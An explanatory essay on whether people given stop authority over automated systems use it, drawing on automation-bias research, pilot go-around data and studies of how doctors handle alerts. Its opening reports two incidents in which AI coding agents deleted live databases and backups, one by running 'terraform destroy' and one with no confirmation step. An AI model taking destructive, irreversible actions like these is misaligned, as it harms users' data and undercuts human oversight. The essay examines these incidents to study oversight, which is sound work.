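# Do people given the power to stop an automated system use it? Automation bias, time pressure and the named person in charge

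## What is stop authority, and what has to happen for someone to use it?

Stop authority is the recognised power to refuse, halt or reverse what an automated system proposes or does, without asking anyone first. A pilot has it over an autopilot, and a software engineer has it over an AI agent, an AI system that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as files, programs or websites. Organisations that automate risky work often give this power to one named individual, the designated person, who also answers for its use. Some laws rest on a similar idea. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires that people oversee high-risk AI systems. Do these people stop the system when they should? Researchers have studied versions of that question for decades.

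In a February 2026 incident, stop authority worked and then failed within about an hour. The engineer Alexey Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, described it in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He was moving a website to Amazon's cloud with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and he let the agent run Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud servers and databases from a written description. Terraform relies on a record of what already exists, called the state file, which Grigorev had left on his old computer.

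Grigorev first suspected a problem when he saw a long list of new resources being created on a system that should already have had them. He halted the agent, asked why, and cancelled the command, which had already created some duplicates. He told the agent to remove only those duplicates. Meanwhile, he fetched the old Terraform folder and pointed the agent to it. He did not notice when the agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which described a live platform for online courses. The agent then output a message that it would run "terraform destroy" because deleting the resources that way would be cleaner. This "looked logical" to Grigorev, and he let it run. The command deleted the automatic backups and the live database, which held two and a half years of students' homework and projects. Amazon's support staff found a surviving copy and restored it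 24 hours later.

A lack of authority cannot explain the loss. Grigorev didn't need permission to stop the agent, knew how to do it, and had already done it once that evening.

### Automation bias and complacency

Part of the explanation is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of checking for oneself, even when other information contradicts it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two kinds of error that result. A commission error is following a wrong automated instruction, as Grigorev did when he went along with the destroy command. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not report it. Grigorev's overlooking of the swapped state file comes close to this, as his account mentions no alert about the swap. The paper also cites an extreme case that did not involve AI. Faulty accounting software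 at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches, because users of the system accepted its errors despite substantial evidence against them.

Complacency is a related term, and the two are easy to confuse. It means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants, usually because other work competes for attention. After testing Tesla's driver-assistance system in 2016, Jon McNeill, then the company's president, said he had grown so comfortable with it that he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails and calls. Complacency does harm only when the system produces a fault, so a complacent person can go for months without an error if no fault occurs.

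Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, in their 2010 review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, explained both complacency and automation bias by how people allot attention. Someone with several things to do pays less attention to whatever a reliable machine already handles. Usually nothing bad follows, and the person learns that the skipped check was unnecessary. Parasuraman and Manzey called this "learned carelessness". By attention they meant more than where someone looks, since a person can look straight at a contradicting figure and fail to take it in. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, add that diverting attention from a system that works well is rational, which makes it hard to argue anyone out of the habit. But the person is learning from how often the system fails, and a long period without failures gives almost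 no information about how much harm the next one will do.

### From holding the power to a stop that holds

Stop authority can prevent harm only if the person notices something, judges it to be wrong, decides that stopping is worth it, and acts in time, and if the stop then takes effect and is upheld. The closest published match to this sequence is the framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which divides oversight into monitoring and intervention. For monitoring, information must be available and the person must detect and interpret it. For intervention, the person must be able and willing to act, and the action must be feasible in the circumstances.

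To notice a problem, a person must first be able to see signs of it. Gaube and colleagues list the usual obstacles: the signs are hidden, arrive late, are spread across several systems, or appear too briefly on the interface. The list of new resources on Grigorev's screen looked odd, but he did not notice that one file had replaced another.

A person can notice a warning sign and still misjudge it. Grigorev read the message about the destroy command, followed its reasoning and approved of it because he believed the state file listed only the duplicates. Both prior beliefs and the system's own output affect how people interpret a sign. Sterz and colleagues explain that a person who sees the output before forming a view becomes selectively aware of evidence that agrees with it. One remedy they discuss is to withhold the output until the person has reached a view alone.

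A person may also see the fault, judge it correctly and still let it pass. Stopping costs effort, delay and sometimes money or reputation, and a mistaken stop can do harm of its own. Small administrative burdens may matter here too. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after every override may leave a bad output alone if they expect to have no good explanation for their intervention. (An override is any act against an automated output.)

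A person also needs enough time to stop the system. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reported founder Jer Crane's account that there was no request for confirmation first. The data turned out to be recoverable two days later. Anyone watching would have had nine seconds to notice the deletion, work out that it was wrong, decide to stop it and reach for the keyboard. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person may have no causal power over a system when the option to intervene lasts only a split second, even if they have formal authority to stop it.

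Finally, the stop has to work. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to make a difference, such as a stop button that malfunctions or an arrangement where others ignore the person's action by default. A stop is also ineffective if a manager restarts the system ten minutes later. Partial stops are a subtler problem. Grigorev's first intervention was correct and fairly prompt, but the command had already created some resources, and he lost the database during the clean-up.

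A failure at any of these five steps prevents an effective stop. Suppose, for illustration, that a person gets through each step nine times in ten, given success at the one before. The chance of an effective stop is then 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Making one step perfect raises it only to 66%. This is one way to understand a warning from the EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), that just including a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes. Naming a person most directly affects the decision that stopping is worth it, because it settles whose decision it is and gives that person a reason to care. It may also make them look more carefully, but it cannot give them more time than the nine seconds available or repair a broken stop button.

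### Refusing, interrupting and dismissing a warning

Studies of human oversight count several different acts as overrides, and the differences affect what a result means.

One way to use stop authority is to refuse a proposed action while the system waits for an answer. Many AI agents work this way through permission prompts, which are requests for a person's approval before the agent takes an action. The prompt alerts the person to the action, so they have less to notice on their own, and they don't have to hurry to stop it in time. But people pay less attention when they approve many requests and nearly all of them are harmless (approval fatigue).

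Interrupting a running process is harder than answering a permission prompt. Ignoring a prompt holds up the action, but a running process will finish unless the person steps in. They have to decide when to do so without a cue, and part of the damage may already be done by then.

The remaining act is dismissing an automated warning in order to carry on. A doctor who clicks past a drug alert acts against an automated output, as does an engineer who kills a runaway process, but only the engineer halts the work. A high rate of dismissed warnings therefore shows that people will disagree with a machine when doing so lets them continue. It isn't evidence that they would disagree when that means stopping, which brings delay and awkward explanations. Someone with a strong preference for getting on with the job would, for that reason, both dismiss most warnings and approve most proposals.

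In Grigorev's account, the agent advised him before the trouble began to keep the new website's infrastructure separate from the course platform's. He overruled the advice to save perhaps five to ten dollars a month. Later he let the destroy command run. A tally of his overrides would count the first decision as independence and the second as deference, but both times he chose the option that kept the project moving.

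### Catch rate and rejection rate

We learn little from counting refusals, even when the refusals are real. If a hypothetical reviewer checks 1,000 outputs, 10 of which are faulty, and rejects 30, we can't tell from that count how many of the faulty ones the reviewer caught.

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 2 | 28 | 30 |
| Approved | 8 | 962 | 970 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

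The reviewer rejected 30 of 1,000 outputs, a rejection rate of 3%, which an organisation could present as proof that the reviewer is active and does not rubber-stamp. The catch rate, the share of faulty outputs that the person stops, is 2 out of 10, or 20%. The other 28 rejections were needless stops, meaning stops of outputs that were fine. The rejection rate would also be 3% for a reviewer who rejected 30 outputs and caught 9 of the faults, or for one who rejected 30 at random and caught, on average, fewer than one.

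Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to this problem. The theory separates two things that a rejection rate mixes together. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the person can tell faulty outputs from sound ones. The criterion, written c, is how much evidence the person demands before calling something faulty. If H is the catch rate and F the share of sound outputs that the person stops, then

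d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into the matching point on the standard normal curve. The invented reviewer has H = 0.20 and F = 28/990, or about 0.028. That gives a d′ of about 1.07, which is modest but well above the zero of pure guessing, and a c of about 1.37, which is strict.

If the same reviewer, no better at spotting faults, lowers the criterion to a neutral zero, the catch rate rises to about 70%, or 7 of the 10 faults, but needless stops rise from 28 to roughly 290. Few organisations would tolerate that for long, which explains much of why reviewers of mostly sound systems end up strict. If telling reviewers to be more vigilant changes only their criterion, each extra catch comes with dozens more needless stops. Better information or more time could raise d′ itself, which is the only way to catch more faults without more needless stops.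 Measuring d′ or the criterion requires knowing which outputs were faulty. Where nobody rechecks the approvals, the 8 faults missed under the strict criterion never appear in the statistics.

### Why people miss rare faults

The example used 10 faults in 1,000 because a system good enough to deploy is usually right. The rarity of faults itself makes people more likely to miss them. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and know it mainly from experiments in which people search pictures for a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) recounts the original study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reading an agent's log differs from searching pictures, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but the mechanisms seem general enough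 that people would probably still miss more faults when faults are rare.

People who expect to find nothing demand more evidence before they report a target and give up the search sooner, according to the standard explanation set out in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026). Their ability to tell targets from non-targets hardly changes. Feedback strengthens the expectation, because people learn from a long run of confirmed "nothing there" answers that "nothing there" is the safe reply. In some classification tasks without feedback, the effect reverses and people count more and more borderline items as targets. A reviewer whose approvals never lead to visible trouble is probably closer to the people who receive feedback.

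A recent experiment suggests that attention plays a larger part. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in half of the displays for one group and in a tenth for the other. After a quarter of the searches, the program asked whether the person had been thinking about the task or something else. The group with rare targets missed more of them, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the difference, which surprised the researchers. This is a single study that relies on people's own reports of their thoughts, and even its rare targets were far more common than faults in many automated systems. Participants also received no feedback, so the strict criterion could still be a second cause where people do receive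 it.

Rewards or instructions can shift a person's criterion for stopping the system, though this leads to the needless stops described above. Wandering attention is harder to correct with instructions, and it worsens the longer the watch lasts, a pattern known as vigilance decline. Gaube and colleagues conclude that people are poorly suited to long stretches of passive monitoring. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person cannot help drifting off. They class this as a loss of self-control, separate from bad intentions. The overseer may want to do the job well and have a working stop button within reach, but still not be watching when the fault occurs.

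## Do pilots stop when the automation or the approach is wrong?

Airline pilots ought to be good at using stop authority. They train for it, they can disconnect the automation or abandon a landing without asking anyone, and their own lives depend on the result. Researchers have studied pilots in two quite different situations. In simulators, they have tested whether pilots and students will disagree with an automated aid that is sometimes wrong. In airline operations, they have counted how often pilots abandon a landing when company rules require it. This mostly means breaking off their own work with little time left, often with no machine to disagree with, so neither kind of result can substitute for the other.

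### A false engine-fire alert

In 1998 the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka and two colleagues published an experiment in which professional pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Aviation Today, a trade publication, describes the set-up. The displays closely resembled those of a Boeing 747-400, including the system that monitors the engines and shows messages to the crew. The researchers programmed that system to show a false warning of an engine fire. Before the flight, they had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could show whether an engine was on fire.

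Nearly all of the pilots shut down the engine. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer.

One reason may be that they thought they had followed it. *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) reports that when the pilots explained the shutdown, they recalled seeing several other indicators that confirmed the fire, but those indicators had not been present. Mosier calls this "phantom memory" and reports that it turned up again in a 2001 study. She argues that experience can work against a pilot in an automated cockpit, because an expert who knows what a fire looks like on the instruments tends to see the whole pattern once one part appears. If that is right, a person's honest statement that they checked an automated output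 is weak evidence that they did.

The pilots had the authority to act and used it decisively, but they had misjudged the situation. They shut down the engine needlessly instead of dismissing the alert and flying on. Since the shutdown was itself a stop, the experiment does not show that pilots are reluctant to stop things.

The pilots' own questionnaire answers count against defending the shutdown on the grounds that a real fire is much worse than losing one of a 747's four engines. A better objection to the trial is that every pilot had the automated system, so we cannot tell how many would have shut down the engine without it. Aviation Today mentions a separate study in which 25% of pilots with traditional paper checklists shut down an engine, against 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the engine's condition automatically.

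### The same task with and without an aid

Skitka later made the comparison directly in an experiment with 80 students, half of whom had an automated aid, and described it in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Each student flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep the aircraft on a moving target, and they had to press the right button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. There were 100 of these events. The aided group saw an on-screen message announcing each event and giving the correct response, except that six events had no message and another six had a wrong instruction. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the map and gauges, which were on the same screen, were always correct, so they could always check the aid against them.

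Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events, while students with it missed 2.44. These misses are omission errors. The aided students also made commission errors, following an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Nearly half of the aided students followed at least five, and only one followed none.

Even so, the aided group handled more events correctly overall, 88.67 against 83.68. The table shows where the difference came from. The unaided group's result on the events with a wrong instruction is the total minus the other rows.

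| Average number handled correctly | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the aid announced correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 events that the aid did not announce | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) wrote in the published abstract of *Does automation bias decision-making?* that unaided participants outperformed those with the aid, which holds for the 12 events where the aid failed. With the aid, students got about 11 more routine events right but about 6 more of those 12 wrong, so the aid did more harm than good if an error when it fails is more than about 1.8 times as serious as a routine one. In a real cockpit, failing to catch the automation's mistake could easily be that much more serious.

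In the NASA report's discussion of the results, Skitka says the aided students were 65% accurate on the six unannounced events, but they missed an average of 2.44, or 41%, which makes their accuracy 59%. The 65% appears to be the commission error rate, meaning the share of wrong instructions that students followed. They followed an average of 3.92 out of six, which is 65%, and Aviation Today's account of the 1999 article also gives 41% for misses and 65% for wrong instructions followed.

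The students deferred to the aid even though they underrated it. They thought it announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%, so their estimates do not suggest that too much faith in the aid caused these errors. Responsibility may have mattered more. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds (the correlation was 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors). However, they answered these questions after the task, so some may have been trying to explain their own performance. Mosier reports a similar pattern among the professional pilots. Those who felt more accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors.

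In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tried to reduce the errors through training. Students told that they *could* check the aid's instructions followed 3.84 of the six wrong ones, and those told that they *must* check followed 3.31, which was not a reliable improvement. A third group learned about automation bias, including both kinds of error and how to avoid them. They did reliably better, following 2.59, but that was still 43% of the wrong instructions. None of the training reduced omission errors. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen made no difference, and neither did a second crew member. A duty to check evidently does little by itself to prevent errors, even when people have just been told about it and can see the correct answer at a glance.

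The participants were students with nothing at stake, and their aid failed in 12 events out of 100, far more often than cockpit equipment does. But real flying may not be safer in this respect. Professional pilots did no better with the false fire alert, and the research on rare targets suggests that people miss a larger share of failures when failures are less common.

Mosier describes the crash of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg in January 1992. The crew apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but they seem to have had the automation in a different mode, in which the setting "−33" produces a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft descended at almost exactly that rate and hit a mountain several miles short of the airport. The two set-ups looked very much alike on the cockpit displays. The pilots could have stopped the descent at any point, but only if they had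 noticed that the mode was wrong.

### Abandoning a landing

In a go-around, the pilots break off a landing, add power and climb away, usually to try again. They can do this until they deploy the thrust reversers on the runway. Airlines generally require a go-around when the approach is unstable, meaning that below a certain height the aircraft's speed, rate of descent, flight path or configuration is outside set limits. Under widely used guidelines, that height is 1,000 feet in cloud and 500 feet in clear conditions.

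About 4% of approaches are unstable, and pilots abandon only about 3% of those, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017). Out of 10,000 approaches, 400 would be unstable, and pilots would abandon 12 of those and land from the other 388, breaking the rule that they must go around.

Abandoning an unstable approach tests whether pilots can stop under time pressure, and only occasionally whether they will veto a machine. An aircraft 1,000 feet up and descending at 1,000 feet per minute reaches the ground in a minute. In one group of pilots who described continuing an unstable approach to landing, 44% were flying by hand when they recognised the problem, 29% were using the automation and 26% were using a combination. To stop, most of these pilots would have had to give up a plan they were carrying out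 themselves and had nearly finished.

To find out why so few do, the foundation commissioned a survey from a consultancy, the Presage Group. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) reports the answers of 2,340 pilots from around the world. Each pilot described either their most recent unstable approach that ended in a landing or their most recent go-around. About half of the pilots had experienced both within five years, and the researchers chose at random which one these pilots described. Differences between the two randomly chosen groups therefore reflect the events and how pilots saw them, rather than how cautious or reckless the pilots were. The figures below come from those two groups.

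A lack of permission to go around does not explain the landings. Whichever event they described, pilots strongly expected their company to support a go-around, with average scores of about 5 on a six-point scale. Only 4% to 7% said their company reprimanded pilots for going around. Pilots were equally confident in their ability to fly the manoeuvre, and they rated the influence of company pressure to land on their decision as very low.

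Pilots who went around rated the approach 4.20 out of 6 on average for being risky or unmanageable, while those who landed rated it 2.36. Those who landed also scored lower on most measures of awareness, such as anticipating threats and having a gut feeling that something was wrong.

Blajev and Curtis also blame the rules, which they say pilots regard as unrealistic. In another part of the survey, pilots gave their own standards for when to go around. On average, they thought the aircraft should be on the right path by about 800 feet, but that they could still correct its speed or rate of descent at around 500. A rule that requires everything to be in order at 1,000 feet will seem overcautious to a pilot who thinks this. But this cannot explain why some pilots landed and others went around, because both groups agreed with their company's policies to a similar degree, with averages of 4.24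 out of six for those who landed and 4.29 for those who went around.

Pilots who landed and pilots who went around reported similarly weak enforcement. Only 45% of those who landed and 50% of those who went around said that their company reprimanded people for continuing an unstable approach, a difference that is not statistically reliable. The criteria and the lack of enforcement may both help keep go-arounds rare across the industry without explaining why a pilot goes around on one day and lands on another.

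The managers responsible for enforcement often did not know that pilots were not complying. In a parallel survey of 128 airline managers, fewer than half estimated their own company's compliance rate, and their average estimate was 34%. Nine in ten managers worked at companies with a programme that analyses recorded flight data, so most could presumably have found out. Few managers responded to the survey, and Blajev and Curtis suspect that those who did were more concerned about the problem than most.

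Good outcomes also encourage pilots to continue unstable approaches. Those who had landed from one mostly described the landing as normal, and few reported a hard touchdown or reduced control on the runway. Blajev and Curtis describe the result as "normalization of deviance", in which people break a rule without consequences until breaking it becomes the usual practice. This process closely resembles the learned carelessness of people who stop checking a reliable machine.

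These accounts may be unreliable because the pilots were recalling events from about three years earlier, on average. The phantom memories in the engine-fire experiment also show how readily pilots reconstruct what they saw to fit what they did. A pilot who landed safely may remember the approach as less risky because it ended well. Some of the gap in perceived risk is probably real, but we can't tell from the survey how large it was at 500 feet.

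### When landing may be the right decision

Most of the 97% of unstable approaches that pilots continue end safely, so the 3% figure does not mean that pilots misjudged them all. Blajev and Curtis accept that some unstable approaches carry much less risk than others. An aircraft slightly too fast above a long, dry runway can break the same rule as one slightly too fast above a short, wet one. Blajev and Curtis even concluded that the foundation's existing guidance might encourage go-arounds from very low-risk approaches.

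Going around is also dangerous. Flight crews report that one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits, and loss of control is more likely during a go-around than in other phases of flight. A US aviation safety team, the ALG JSAIT, found that pilots typically exceed more limits when they start a go-around from anywhere other than the published point, which would include many late decisions to go around. Abandoning every unstable approach would therefore sometimes be riskier than landing.

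The 3% therefore measures how often pilots follow the rule to abandon unstable approaches, not how often they abandon dangerous ones. If, for illustration, 20 of the 400 unstable approaches were dangerous, the 12 go-arounds could have included 12 of those 20 or none of them. Some evidence suggests that pilots choose better than at random. In the survey, 20% of the pilots who went around reported wind shear, a sudden change in wind speed or direction, compared with 13% of those who landed. Poor visibility of the runway and a contaminated runway surface were each about twice as common among the go-arounds.

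Still, an unstable approach is a warning sign. Kaya's *Exploring unstable approaches in aviation utilising functional resonance analysis method* cites figures from the airlines' trade association for 2012 to 2016, in which 16% of approach and landing accidents involved an unstable approach. If 4% of approaches are unstable, an unstable approach is four to five times as likely as a stable one to end in an accident. This is a rough estimate from two sets of data, and bad weather probably accounts for part of the difference, since it can cause both the instability and the accident. The risk in any one case is still very small, so a pilot could continue many unstable approaches without learning that they are more dangerous.

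Many of the pilots who landed later questioned the decision. Asked whether they should have decided differently, they averaged 4.15 out of six, compared with 1.43 for pilots who had gone around. It seems likely that most of the 388 landings in the earlier example would be harmless and a fair number reasonable, but that pilots also continue many approaches they later think they should have abandoned.

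### Whether compliance has improved

There is little sign that pilots now abandon more unstable approaches. *Go-Arounds Are Normal and Expected Outcome*, published by the aviation news outlet AIN in August 2026, reported that a safety notice from the UK's Civil Aviation Authority described a rise in unstable approaches continued to landing as a "concerning trend". The article still puts the share that end in a go-around at 3% to 5%, though this figure comes from historical US data rather than a new measurement. It calls the shortage of go-arounds a decades-old problem.

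A couple of airlines told the foundation's project that their compliance rates were close to 100%. If so, an airline can change how often its pilots comply. But the airlines reported these figures themselves, and the managers' survey gives reason to be careful with them. Managers who cited their own company's flight data gave an average compliance rate of 44%, which is hard to reconcile with an industry rate of about 3%.

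Blajev and Curtis recommend that airlines revise the criteria so that pilots find them credible, set targets for compliance, and follow up every landing from an unstable approach without punishing the crew. Their priority, for airlines that can install it, is an automatic alert for unstable approaches, which they think could be the most effective single measure. An automated callout leaves little to interpret, can repeat for as long as the problem lasts, and does not depend on a junior pilot's willingness to challenge the captain.

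The simulator studies give reasons both for and against this idea. Pilots acted on the engine-fire message and hardly questioned whether it was true, so an alert might well prompt the go-arounds that a written rule does not. But that message was false, and crews who came to depend on an alert might also overlook an unstable approach that it failed to detect, as Skitka's students overlooked events they were not told about. An alert also doesn't guarantee that a crew will stop the approach. The Flight Safety Foundation has described a Boeing 737 freighter whose crew heard several "sink rate" alerts, which warned that they were descending too fast, but continued the unstable approach.

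## Why do doctors dismiss most computer alerts yet follow wrong computer advice?

When a doctor enters a prescription, hospital software checks it against the patient's record and may show a warning, for example that the new drug interacts with one the patient already takes. Doctors dismiss most of these warnings. But in experiments where a computer suggests a diagnosis, doctors often follow the suggestion even when it is wrong. Neither a general habit of deferring to machines nor a general distrust of them would explain both findings.

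### How often doctors override medication alerts, and how often they are right to

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. Doctors most often said they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before. Every one of these overrides let a prescription go ahead.

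Override rates also don't measure whether the doctors were wrong. Across the studies, expert reviewers judged from 29.4% to 100% of the overrides appropriate. Much of that variation comes from differences in which alerts the researchers sampled and what standard they applied.

Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, examined drug-interaction alerts at 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. They took the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates and drew eight overrides from each. They judged 338 of these 496 overrides (68.2%) appropriate, mainly because the drug combination was not among the dangerous ones. They then checked the patients' records to see whether prescribers had acted on the reasons they gave. In 121 of the appropriate overrides, the prescriber had promised to monitor the patient, but did so in only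 43. The records supported the prescriber's reason in 214 of the 338 appropriate overrides, so only 43% of all 496 were both appropriate and supported by the record.

In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014) studied kidney-related alerts at the same practices over the same three years. They judged a much smaller share of overrides appropriate, only 85 of 289 (29.4%). Like the drug-interaction study, theirs drew heavily on prescribers who override a lot, but this probably made little difference, because 28.4% of those prescribers' overrides were appropriate, compared with 31.6% of other prescribers' overrides. The way each study judged overrides probably mattered more. Cho and colleagues looked in each patient's record for evidence supporting the override, such as a temporary dip in kidney function,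 while the drug-interaction study started from how dangerous the drug combination was.

The lowest figure comes from an emergency department in Seoul and measures how relevant the alerts were, not how well doctors responded to them. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, found that only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) were clinically relevant. They had picked 20 alerts that doctors often overrode, expecting these to be less relevant, and left out drug interactions, so the 7.3% describes some of the hospital's worst alerts. The reviewers thought 340 of 355 overrides (96%) were justified.

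| Type of alert | Overrides judged | How the researchers chose them | Share judged right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interactions (Slight and colleagues) | 496 | From the 62 heaviest overriders | 68% |
| Kidney function (Cho and colleagues) | 289 | From prescribers with over 20 alerts, mostly heavy overriders | 29% |
| Emergency department (Park and colleagues) | 355 | From 20 often-overridden alerts | 96% |

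The Seoul doctors were also more discerning than their 93% override rate suggests. They overrode more than half of the relevant alerts, but they heeded 13 of 28 (46%), compared with at most 14 of the 354 irrelevant ones (4%). This contrast may be exaggerated, because the reviewers judged relevance partly by whether the alert had helped the doctor, and they often disagreed with one another.

Doctors who receive many irrelevant warnings start to override them by routine, including the few that could prevent harm. This is usually called alert fatigue. The Seoul sample had about 13 irrelevant alerts for every relevant one, so a doctor who expected the next alert to be useless would nearly always be right. The kidney study offers some support for fatigue. Prescribers who received more than 20 alerts overrode 90.5% of them, compared with 70% for those who received fewer, though the two groups may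 have had different patients. Fatigue from false alarms can't be the whole explanation, because the Harvard-affiliated practices had already pruned their drug-interaction alerts to remove false alarms, and prescribers still overrode 60% of them.

### What happens when the computer's advice is wrong

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard set of categories that helps determine a patient's next steps. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

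| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. That group had only five people, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that published the study.

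The radiologists never rated mammograms without a suggestion, so the table compares their scores after good and bad advice, with no scores for unaided reading. Good advice probably raised some of the scores in the middle column, so the bad advice probably did less damage than the gap of up to 60 points implies. The ratings also had no consequences for patients, and the suggestions were wrong far more often than AI systems in clinical use are. But the high error rate may not have inflated the result, because rare errors are easier to miss and frequent ones gave the radiologists more chances to grow suspicious.

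*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a smaller study in which ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations both with and without AI prompts. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 39%, compared with 71% when they read the same cases alone. The additional misses were omission errors, like those of Skitka's students. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors in the test set, so the drop may be a different size in ordinary screening.

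Wrong advice from language models has a similar effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while those with error-free recommendations scored 84.9%. The gap was 14 points after adjustment. If the planted errors did not affect scores on the other three cases, the gap on the three faulty ones was about 28 points.

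The physicians chose whether to look at the advice, and about 70% in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Everyone in the trial had received the 20 hours of training, so the trial shows that the training did not remove the problem, but not whether it reduced it. Explanations may not protect much either. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations did not significantly help.

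Some doctors who appear to follow wrong advice would have made the same mistake alone. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant generated diagnoses in every consultation but displayed them in only some. When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its error in 55.8% of consultations where its diagnoses were displayed and 38.8% where they were hidden, after adjusting for differences between doctors and cases. The 17-point difference is a better estimate of the assistant's influence than the 55.8%, but it was not statistically reliable.

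The assistant helped overall. Doctors included the right diagnosis in their list of up to three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant, compared with 62.3% without it. One of the three researchers works for the company that makes it. The doctors without it had no reference material, which probably made the assistant look more useful than it would be in a real clinic.

### Why doctors take the cheaper course

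Doctors may have learned which computers to trust, but that can't explain how they responded to the kidney alerts. Many medication alerts are false alarms, while diagnostic AI is often right. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women in which AI-supported reading of mammograms raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000. A doctor who dismissed alerts and accepted diagnostic suggestions would therefore often do well. But prescribers overrode 78.2% of the kidney alerts, and reviewers thought about seven in ten of the sampled overrides were mistakes.

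The effort each response takes explains more. A doctor who sees a medication alert has already chosen a drug. Dismissing the alert takes a few seconds, while heeding it means finding an alternative and perhaps explaining the change to the patient. Accepting a suggested diagnosis also takes a few seconds, while rejecting it means forming a different judgement and being ready to defend it. So doctors who dismiss a good alert and doctors who accept a bad diagnosis may both be saving themselves effort.

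In a related hypothesis, Sánchez suggests that a doctor can quickly inspect a spot that the AI has marked on an image, but that checking a complete diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) reports that people defer more to AI output as it becomes harder to verify. Doctors don't have to treat machines differently from people for this to happen. In one experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert.

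The weakness of this explanation is that almost any choice can be called the easier one after the fact. It needs testing on cases where we could have said beforehand which choice was easier.

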